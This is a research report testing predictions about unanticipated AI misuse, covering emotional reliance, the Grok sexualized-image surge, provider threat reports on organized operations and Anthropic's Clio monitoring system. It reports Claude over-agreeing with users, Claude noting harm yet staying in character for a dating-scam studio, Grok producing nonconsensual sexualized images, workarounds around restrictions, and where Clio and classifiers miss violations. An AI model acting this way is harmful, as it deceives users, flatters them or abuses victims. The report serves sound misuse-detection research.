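OpenAI wrote in the same account that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. It already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the use but underestimated it, which counts as unanticipated under this report's test.

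Anthropic did not design Claude for emotional support, but other companies have built products for that purpose. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) quotes app-store descriptions that offer a "Virtual Wife" or a "romantic partner or mentor", so a user who falls in love with one of those characters is using the app as its provider intended.

Estimates of how many people use AI this way differ widely. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations, removed requests to write stories and other content, and kept the 131,484 in which people had an emotional or psychological need. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations, removed repeat users, and looked for people asking what they should do in their own lives.

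Survey researchers ask people directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collects several national survey results, and Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) adds a newer U.S. result. A third approach is to count what people discuss in public, as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) does for a large Reddit forum.

| Measure | Share | Source |
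|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations for companionship or role-play, 2025 | Under 0.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations with any emotional or psychological motive, 2025 | 2.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations seeking personal guidance, March and April 2026 | About 6% | Anthropic |
| Forum posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy, November 2025 | 3.0% | *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* |
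| UK adults who use AI for emotional purposes every week | 8% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
| US adults who have used AI for social companionship | 16% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
| US adults who use chatbots for mental health | 24% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
| US adults who use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, May 2026 | 27% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
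| People in a global survey who used AI for emotional support, June 2025 | 70.5% | *Playing Games with My Heart* |

The surveys give higher figures partly because they count people rather than conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot once about loneliness and 200 times about spreadsheets counts as a full user in a survey, but only one of their 201 logged conversations is about loneliness. The figures also depend on what each study includes. The American survey from May 2026 asked about using AI for amusement as well as for romantic chat. Anthropic's 2026 study included questions about careers and money and left out people who only wanted company, so the company's two figures do not show that emotional use doubled in a year.

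The best evidence of growth comes from studies that used the same measure throughout. On the Reddit forum, the share of posts about emotional support rose from 0.7 percent in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined participants' chat logs and also found that they treated ChatGPT as a companion more often over time, though still much less often than as an assistant or adviser. Many of the companion conversations concerned mental health.

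Most of this use is permitted and counts as misuse only when it harms someone, often the user. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) drew on two surveys of people who used Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters. It linked sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. The link may not be causal, because people who are already withdrawing from others may be more likely to keep talking to a chatbot. Some of the risk also comes from the model. Anthropic found that Claude was too ready to agree with people in 9 percent of all guidance conversations but in 25 percent of those about relationships, where it had heard only one side.

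### Sexualized images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account there. In late 2025 anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

People had been using Grok to undress women in photos for months. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 news report on the practice. In June, the streamer BrookeAB complained publicly that Grok had sexualized her selfie at a stranger's request, according to esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all* (2026).

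On December 29, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, Newswav reports. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

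They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted sexualized images of men and children. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that 65 percent, or about three million, were sexualized. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 images in its sample, so chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction.

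Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. The three studies used different definitions and dates, but in all of them the share was around half of the images Grok generated on X.

X's design helped the practice spread. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post, so everyone who read a thread could see both the request and the result. The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts in which users coached one another on what to ask for. When one victim, a musician called Yukari, protested on X, copycats asked Grok for even more explicit pictures of her, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*. Only 6 percent of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed a recognizable public figure.

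X's risk assessments give some idea of what the company expected. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three reports X had filed mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

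But xAI can hardly have been surprised in December. Besides the news coverage, there had been a letter from a group of organizations in August. One signatory, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, later said the letter had warned that the image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, a better forecast would have helped less than a reason to act on the existing one.

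X at first put the responsibility on users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Around January 8 it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and the following week it barred Grok's account on X from putting real people in revealing clothes. By January 13 and 14 the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 percent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures.

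Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in several other countries opened investigations. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, moved to the decision stage only in October. It also says Reuters found that Grok still sexualized people even when the user said those people had not consented. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when the European ban on such systems took effect. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the safeguards required by the ban can include safe prompt design or abuse detection.

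### Scoring the six predictions

| Prediction | Companionship and emotional support | Sexualized images made with Grok |
|---|---|---|
| PLACE | Untestable: no study compares base rates in open and restricted products | Contradicted: the practice began with tools that took more skill |
| PEOPLE | Untestable: starting a conversation takes no setup | Untestable: a one-line request takes no setup |
| COPYING | Untestable: no study compares wording across accounts | Supported, by a small and biased sample |
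| MOTIVE | Supported, as far as conversations can reveal motives | Contradicted |
| TIMING | Supported, by one match in forum posts | Supported for the surge, though not for the first appearance |
| DISPLACEMENT | Untestable: these studies do not follow anyone whose access ended | Untestable: people found workarounds, but nobody counted those who gave up |

PLACE's prediction fails for the images because it combines two conditions, freedom to change a system and ease of use, that did not occur together. MrDeepfakes, a forum for fake images of real people, already hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analyses 282,154 posts from the message board 4chan, in which three quarters of the requests for resources concerned models, prompts and other tools for making images independently. People can change a downloaded model far more than they can change Grok, but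 they need more skill to run it. Grok's ease of use seems to have affected the scale of the misuse rather than where it began.

Ease of use doesn't fully explain the abuse either, since ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana are about as easy to use as Grok. CIR's *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by investigators of online abuse, notes that both had more safeguards and far less visible abuse. Some of the difference may be because people use those products mostly in private, where outsiders can't see abuse.

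The evidence on COPYING also comes from CIR, which collected 1,625 requests for abusive images during one hour on January 7. More than half contained similar or repeated wording. But the investigators found the posts by searching for keywords, which favours posts that resemble one another. Short commands can also be similar without any copying, because there are few ways to phrase a request for a bikini. The prediction that misuse leaves near-identical traces holds here, but its explanation, that people borrow requests without changing them, remains unproven.

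The 4chan data come closer to testing PEOPLE, since making these images independently does take effort. About 81,000 posts came from people making images, nearly 10,000 from people requesting them, and 3,659, or 1.3 percent, from "educators" who gave instructions. This looks a little like Mackay's office, with many users and few helpers. But these are counts of posts, not people, and they do not show whether the makers depended on the educators.

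MOTIVE has the most interesting result because the two cases point in opposite directions. Anthropic saw coaching and counselling conversations occasionally turn into companionship, although the person had not come for that. Emotional dependence may also develop over many conversations that each look harmless, but Anthropic could not measure this because it did not follow individual users. The support is limited, however, because conversation logs record what people do with a model but not why, as *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) points out. Half of the 36 graduate students interviewed for that paper used chatbots for personal advice, and only an interview could establish what each of them wanted from it.

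The purpose of most Grok requests was clear from their wording. A reply telling Grok to remove the clothes of the woman in the picture does not look permitted, and a reviewer can recognize it without reading a second conversation. However, some influencers and models asked Grok to alter their own photographs to get attention. The wording might be the same in both cases, but X can check whether the requester posted the picture.

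The prediction about timing has better support. The forum study dates the growth in posts about emotional support, and about attachment to AI, to around May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. This is only one match, found afterwards, and a release may change what people discuss on a forum more than what they do. The fourteenfold rise in Grok's images is stronger evidence, but the new feature and Musk's picture came only two days apart, so the figures cannot separate their effects. People had also been making such images on X since at least May.

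The Grok surge also does not fit the mechanism behind the prediction very well. Grok's users were responding to a new feature and to other people's examples, whereas many of the staff Mackay studied were trying to get back something they had lost. However, examples had prompted changes at Athena too.

An overall average can also hide a surge like this. *Asking Grok* (2026) classified prompts from 169,137 exchanges on X and found that 54.4 percent asked Grok to check a fact or supply context, while 0.4 percent were classified as harassment. A provider that knew only such an overall rate might have thought harassment too rare to address.

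The evidence on DISPLACEMENT is suggestive. After X restricted Grok's account, some people got it to draw leotards and one-piece bathing suits instead of bikinis. On January 9, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make abusive images of children. On 4chan, mentions of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, after the model-sharing site Civitai removed its models of real people in May. These cases show that some people kept trying, but the prediction fails only if most people give up. Testing it would mean following the same users from X to Grok's website and to other companies' products.

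Users still had other options. The day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

### Whether earlier demand explains as much

A forecaster could have predicted both practices from what people already did online, without reading any CSCW research. The company behind the companion app Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025, so plenty of people wanted a machine to talk to.

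Demand for sexualized images was just as visible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pupils using "nudify apps" on their classmates, and cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 percent said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without consent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) documents requests for such images on 4chan, which targeted private individuals as well as celebrities. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the problem on X went well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

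This simpler explanation can predict which harm to expect, which appropriation theory cannot do. A brief look at the existing forums would have been enough to make that prediction.

But OpenAI also reasoned from precedent in 2020 and was misled. Influence operations were a real and well-documented problem, and the company based its length caps on how people had run them. Racist fantasies and spam for quack remedies had an equally long history on the internet. A list of likely misuses based on earlier demand would have included all three without showing which would be most common among GPT-3's users.

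Earlier demand also does little to predict when misuse will surge. People wanted to undress strangers in photographs throughout 2025, yet the surge came in the last days of December, when a new feature and a famous example made the practice easy and conspicuous. A provider relying on TIMING would have known to watch most closely just after the launch. A careful product-safety team would probably have done that anyway, especially for a feature that made it easier to do something many people were known to want.

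Both cases are well documented because they became large, which makes any explanation of them look better than it is. Companies have presumably released many other features when demand was already obvious, without a scandal, and those releases go unreported. A fairer test of TIMING against earlier demand would compare the misuse that followed every image-editing feature the main providers launched in 2025 and 2026, including features that were followed by little misuse.

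## Testing the predictions on organized misuse

Organized misuse is a harder test of the theory than the requests for Grok to undress strangers, which took one line of text and no plan. The criminal groups, companies and state agencies that misuse models have staff, budgets and an aim they chose in advance, whereas the theory was based on office workers who adapted their tools while doing their jobs.

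### What the threat reports leave out

Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which a provider describes operations that it has found and banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly training one model on another's answers). According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had stopped and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

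Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so they cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is. Two other figures suggest how much such a selection omits. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. If both estimates are right, scammers used it at least several hundred thousand times a month. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

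The reports also leave out any misuse the providers missed. Anthropic learned of a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner network, and of a campaign in Kenya from OpenAI. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a network that wrote about African politics. Without these tips, the operations might have gone on for longer, and nobody knows how many similar ones are still running.

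### Five organized operations

In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to pose as single people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The customers, who believed that everyone on the apps was human, paid to keep the conversations going. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make live video calls and do other things that Claude could not. A small model from another company suggested replies for these workers, and an image model made profile pictures. Claude's main contribution was to keep up thousands of conversations at once.

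A model contributed much less to a smear campaign in Japan. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in October 2025 for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports described a wider programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public posts but could not verify them all. The YouTube videos it traced to the Takaichi campaign had fewer than ten views each.

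In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service, used the model in place of a team of engineers to build a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. The finished system runs on locally installed models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but not the surveillance.

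Operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba wanted Claude's answers as training material. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It reports that Alibaba used the exchanges to improve its own Qwen models, which compete with Claude. Because Anthropic was harmed by the activity and also investigated it, outside confirmation would be more valuable here than in the other cases.

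SentinelLABS, an outside security team, uncovered the spam program described in its report *AkiraBot*. The program advertised a dubious search-ranking service through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. It targeted about 420,000 sites and successfully spammed at least 80,000. Its makers were probably sending spam before they used AI, since SentinelLABS found a comment from 2023 that resembled the bot's templates. They later used an OpenAI model to rewrite a template for each site, which made the messages harder to filter than a single repeated text.

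Jacobs writes in *Sophisticated bot uses OpenAI to bypass filters* that the bot reached the 80,000 sites "in just four months", the time between its oldest files, from September 2024, and a log from January 2025. But TechSpot reports that OpenAI disabled the bot's access key, the code that identifies a customer's requests, after SentinelLABS alerted the company. The findings became public in April 2025, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025), so the bot probably ran for closer to seven months. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed it before the alert.

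### Scoring the organized cases

The table scores the six predictions on these five operations and on others from the same reports.

| Prediction | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| PLACE | Untestable | Most of the banned cyber accounts studied used a programming agent, but the share among all accounts is unknown |
| PEOPLE | Partly supported | Some groups taught their methods to others, but two units solved the same problems independently |
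| COPYING | Supported within groups | Operators reused instructions almost word for word; there is less evidence of copying between groups |
| MOTIVE | Half contradicted, half supported | The aims were harmful from the start, but many single conversations looked permitted |
| TIMING | Untestable | Several campaigns followed political events, but nobody compared them with quiet periods |
| DISPLACEMENT | Supported for persistent groups | Several came back or changed models, but nobody counted those that gave up |

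The best evidence on PLACE comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Eighty percent had used Claude Code, which can run commands and work with other tools. PLACE would lead us to expect this, but we would expect it anyway, because people who write software tend to choose a programming tool whether or not the software is malicious. Accounts that used only the chat window also had about the same risk score in the study as those that used Claude Code. The study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample was not random.

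PEOPLE predicts that a few inventors and translators supply everyone else. Staff at a local state security bureau in China used Claude to help produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual on the procedure for the rest of the bureau. They resemble translators, as does an influence operator who was preparing a course. The manual suggests that an agency can make the role official, as some workplaces that Gantt and Nardi studied did. In cyber operations, several groups used attack software that anyone can download, much as Athena's staff used the files that inventors left open.

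But two Iranian surveillance units that shared neither code nor staff separately used Claude to solve the same problems with a central case-management system. If a model can solve a problem for anyone who describes it, people have less need to borrow someone else's solution. That would weaken the prediction most for technical work, where inventors mattered most at Athena.

The evidence for COPYING is strong, though it mostly shows groups reusing their own material. Influence operators kept their political doctrine in files and reused them nearly verbatim across hundreds of sessions. In Kenya, one operator used the same template, word for word, to write political posts and to advertise shops. AkiraBot shows that such repetition may be visible only to the provider. Each site owner received a different message, but the bot kept sending OpenAI much the same instructions, and every version that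 SentinelLABS examined used one of two keys.

These cases contradict the first claim in MOTIVE, that misuse grows out of ordinary needs, but not the second. The groups set out to deceive people, spy on them or steal. If money counted as an ordinary need, the first claim would fit the dating studio and AkiraBot, but not the smear campaign or the surveillance.

The evidence is much stronger for the other claim, that misuse looks permitted in any single conversation. The dating studio's instructions read like those of a legal companion app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude did note the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A Russian buyer of restricted goods made mundane requests for price quotes and tender documents. OpenAI says a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees falls in a grey zone of requests such as translating a text or building a website.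 One scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places.

There were exceptions. ChatGPT identified the purpose of the plan against Takaichi, and a few scam workers in Cambodia asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Still, the pattern is roughly the reverse of the one with Grok, where the wording of most requests revealed their purpose. Organized groups have more to lose from a ban, so they have more reason to leave their purpose out of their requests.

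The prediction about timing, which concerns people reacting after an interruption, does not fit these groups well. Political events, rather than changes to a model, set the dates. Russian state media spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 2025, and the plan against Takaichi followed her criticism of China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. Election dates are also known in advance, so a group can start work before the event. Guru and colleagues did find that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of their year to 56 percent in the second, but this is a trend rather than a cluster, and they acknowledge that better detection may account for some of it.

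DISPLACEMENT has the most support. An employee with a quota to meet is unlikely to give up after one refusal. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead despite the refusal. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to another. Claude Fable's safeguards led Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, to give up trying to copy the model's cyber abilities and turn to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. A Russian operation called Stop News, which OpenAI had exposed in October 2024, was using ChatGPT again a year later.

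The reports exaggerate this persistence, however, because investigators get a second case to write about only when a group returns. Moving a user elsewhere can also reduce the harm. Anthropic's safeguards restricted a researcher planning risky bird flu experiments to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mostly clerical help.

### Familiar aims and unfamiliar combinations

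In 2022, OpenAI was surprised by the kinds of misuse it saw. The later cases suggest that providers may now foresee what people want to do with a model but not how they will combine it with other tools, models and workers. At least one provider had listed each of the five aims beforehand. Anthropic (2025), for example, had described a romance-scam bot in August, eight months before it found the dating apps.

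| Operation | Aim listed by | Least familiar feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating apps | August 2025, in Anthropic's romance-scam case | Simulated and paid partners in one feed, with models from several companies |
| Campaign against Takaichi | 2020, when OpenAI was preparing for influence operations | Little that was new, apart from using a chatbot to edit status reports |
| Surveillance in Mali | February 2025, when OpenAI reported a social media monitoring tool | One person doing the engineering for a national system |
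| Copying Claude's abilities | Early 2025, when OpenAI began to warn of such copying | The scale, and the use of Claude in Alibaba's own AI research |
| AkiraBot | March 2022, in OpenAI's account of spam | Messages based on the text of each target's website |

The Mali case shows how a familiar aim can take a new form. In October 2025, OpenAI described users who wanted help with proposals and publicity for surveillance tools but did not ask the model to do the monitoring. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that one person had used a model to build a surveillance system for a whole country.

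Guru and colleagues provide the most systematic support. They recorded 13,873 malicious actions, and every one fitted a category in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue had no category for an AI agent that links techniques together and decides what to do next. Using such an agent distinguished the riskiest group they studied, a state-sponsored espionage operation. The operation used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used at least as many.

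This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The researchers summarized each account's activity and then matched its techniques to the catalogue, a method that tends to match every technique to some entry. A gap in the catalogue shows only that its editors had not written an entry, and people at Anthropic or elsewhere may well have expected autonomous attacks.

Some of the combinations were not very new either. OpenAI found in 2025 that groups were fitting AI into their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. The dating apps had a recent precedent in a fake dating agency that OpenAI described in February 2026. The agency targeted men in Indonesia and used both a chatbot and human staff, a mixture OpenAI considered unusual.

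Some of the aims were also unfamiliar. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Moonshot or DeepSeek model, and the companies saved exchanges to train their own models. A provider that had foreseen distillation could easily have failed to predict that a competitor would also present Claude's answers to customers as its own. Several criminal groups targeted access to AI itself, stealing customers' keys to resell them or to run further attacks at the victims' expense.

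A more basic problem is that the way providers find and choose cases favours the hypothesis. Providers look mainly for harms that somebody has already listed, so they are least likely to catch misuse with an unlisted aim. From the cases they catch, they publish those that seem most novel. The published cases would therefore show familiar aims pursued in unusual ways even if neither the aims nor the methods were typical of organized misuse.

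The companies' own interests may also affect which cases they report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one against American data centres and another that criticized US technology policy and was probably linked to false claims about OpenAI. It identifies one apparently new tactic, using invented Chinese immigrants to encourage criticism of the United States. But most of the posts attracted little or no attention, and another company might not have published a report on the campaigns.

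A developer can prohibit a misuse without looking for it. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited weapons development, but the company says the users it caught writing software for rockets and drones belong to a category it identified only after its November 2025 report. It has since introduced detectors for such work. This misuse may therefore still count as unanticipated.

### Why planned misuse fits capability-based models

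The people Mackay studied found uses for a tool as they worked, whereas an organization with a plan starts from the result it wants, divides the work into tasks, and gives each task to whatever can do it most cheaply. The dating studio hired people to make video calls, which Claude could not do, and gave Claude the conversations because it could run thousands at a time. Someone who knew what romance scammers wanted and what models could do in early 2026 might have predicted roughly this arrangement.

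Capability-based threat models work the same way. They help explain why the companies that copied Claude focused on programming, reasoning and tool use, which are among its most valuable abilities. Anthropic applied the same approach to biology. It placed stronger restrictions on its newer models once it could no longer be confident that they would give little help with dangerous research, although its tests could not show that anyone would use them that way.

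Appropriation theory is more useful for describing what happens after the plan is in place. AkiraBot first targeted sites built on one shopping platform, then sites made with other tools, and later live chat windows. OpenAI's finding that criminals fit AI into their existing routines resembles Mackay's conclusion that people often customize software to keep working as before. The aim stays the same while the methods change gradually, and a list of capabilities would not show the order of those changes.

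Tests of dangerous capabilities would not have singled out the scammers who used ChatGPT, because most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. An operation's effect may also depend on things other than the model, such as how many followers its accounts have. A Russian network generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

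## Finding unlisted uses in conversation data

To find a use that nobody has thought of, a provider can sort a large sample of conversations by what people asked for and look for unexpected groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail an early system for doing this, which Anthropic published in December 2024. Anthropic still uses the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and other researchers have since built alternatives and tested its weaknesses.

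### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small Claude model reads each one and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wanted, which language they wrote in, and how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. These answers are called facets. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

Next, another program turns the summary of each request into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The software can treat each list as a position in space and measure the distance between two requests. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so requests for the same thing in different words should be close together.

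Clio then divides the summaries into usage clusters, which are groups of conversations it classes as similar in topic or task. It uses k-means, a standard method in which k is the number of clusters. The program places k centres among the summaries, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its summaries. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stabilise, which reduces the total squared distance between the summaries and their centres. Anthropic adjusts k to the sample size but keeps the values secret, because they could reveal how much coordinated activity can occur without forming its own cluster.

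A larger Claude model then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside it, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. Since there may be thousands of clusters, the model also proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to a category. Repeating this produces a hierarchy with a few dozen categories at the top.

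One example comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. A player of the online game Roblox asked why their crew wanted ranked matches only when the top crews were online. Clio put the request in the cluster "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". Two levels up, the request fell under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", a name too broad to indicate what the player had asked.

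In the last step, staff explore the clusters on a map or in a tree. They can colour the clusters by another facet, by growth, or by how often Claude refused. For example, an analyst browsing the writing category might notice a large cluster called "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimization) and ask for a review. The software does not mark any cluster as new, so finding an unlisted use depends on a person noticing an odd name among thousands.

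### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to the category that fit best. It placed 94 percent of the conversations correctly, compared with 5 percent by chance. It placed 84 percent correctly in a second set about subjects such as drug manufacture and academic cheating. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material and to overlap between the categories.

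These results are better evidence that Clio can sort conversations into known categories than that it can discover new ones. The categories averaged nearly a thousand conversations each, and Clio was given their names for the final step. When it had to create its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst looking for an unusual political use would have little reason to check that category.

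Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Reading and summarizing the conversations accounted for $45 of this. A provider can therefore afford to repeat the analysis often.

For broad questions, clusters are a good substitute for individual conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) used Clio to compare how much different occupations use Claude, and obtained similar results from clusters and from individual conversations. OpenAI's Signals, a regularly updated report on how people use AI, is also meant to show broad patterns, such as changes in use at work.

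Clusters are less reliable for measuring how often something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so a cluster name that first appears this month may not describe a new use. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about a tenth of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

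The descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm, partly because the instructions to Claude slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". It will also find a problem in every conversation if it is asked to find one and cannot answer "none". Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure frequency, and clusters to learn what the categories contain.

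### Three networks of accounts

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policy, it drops the minimum cluster size that protects privacy in research, and a small number of authorized staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. They review the conversations before acting, and Clio's output alone does not trigger a ban. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases that staff found this way.

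In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the usage policy, but the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic found the network in late September 2024, according to its *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the research.

In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The policy forbids such content, but Anthropic generally does not remove an account for a single violation. It removed these because they were acting together. In the remaining case, investigators looked into heavy traffic from several accounts and found that they were reselling access to Claude.

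The role-play case fits COPYING, which predicts near-identical traces, but one operator with many automated accounts could also have produced them by reusing its own text, as other organized groups did. Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many people were involved. They report that several attempts used formats that would have evaded a search for matching text, and that Clio grouped them because their meanings were similar.

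MOTIVE predicts that misuse looks permitted in any single conversation. The keyword requests clearly fit this prediction, but the role-play doesn't, because it broke the rules every time. The resale was misuse because of who was sending the requests and why, which a reviewer could not have learned from the customers' conversations, however many they read. The cases provide little evidence about the prediction's other claim, that misuse grows from ordinary needs, although the resellers presumably wanted money.

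Clio is also most likely to find cases like these, because it groups similar conversations and so mostly detects repeated misuse. Its findings therefore cannot show that misuse is typically repeated.

Anthropic's policy already covered all three uses, so they were not clearly unlisted. In October 2024, the company launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. This came closer to a search for uses it had not anticipated. It also used Clio in the months before that year's US elections, but most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which the policy already banned. Tamkin and colleagues do not name any harmful use from either search that the company had failed to anticipate.

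A 2026 pilot provides better evidence that clusters can reveal uses nobody was looking for. Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each investigate their own questions using about 250,000 conversations. The groups were studying collaboration, people's feelings and the time that coding agents save, but some of their categories contained violations, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic passes aggregated data on such violations to its safeguards team, but does not say whether any of the activities were new to that team.

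In the pilot, the groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some badly worded questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because researchers using the tool cannot read the conversations behind a category.

### Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed

Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio with Anthropic's existing classifiers, which flagged possible violations, on 500,000 conversations. For each cluster, they calculated the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged and the average concern score that Claude gave. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Disagreements between them pointed to mistakes that the classifiers were making on whole groups of conversations.

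| Cluster or subject | Likely error | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes | Too few flags | Flagged 31% of conversations |
| Uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content | Too few flags | Flagged 60% of conversations |
| Translation of sexually explicit text | Too few flags | Often missed violations |
| Résumés and job applications | Too many flags | Often flagged them, perhaps because they contain so much personal information |
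| Programming questions related to security or networks | Too many flags | Flagged several harmless clusters |
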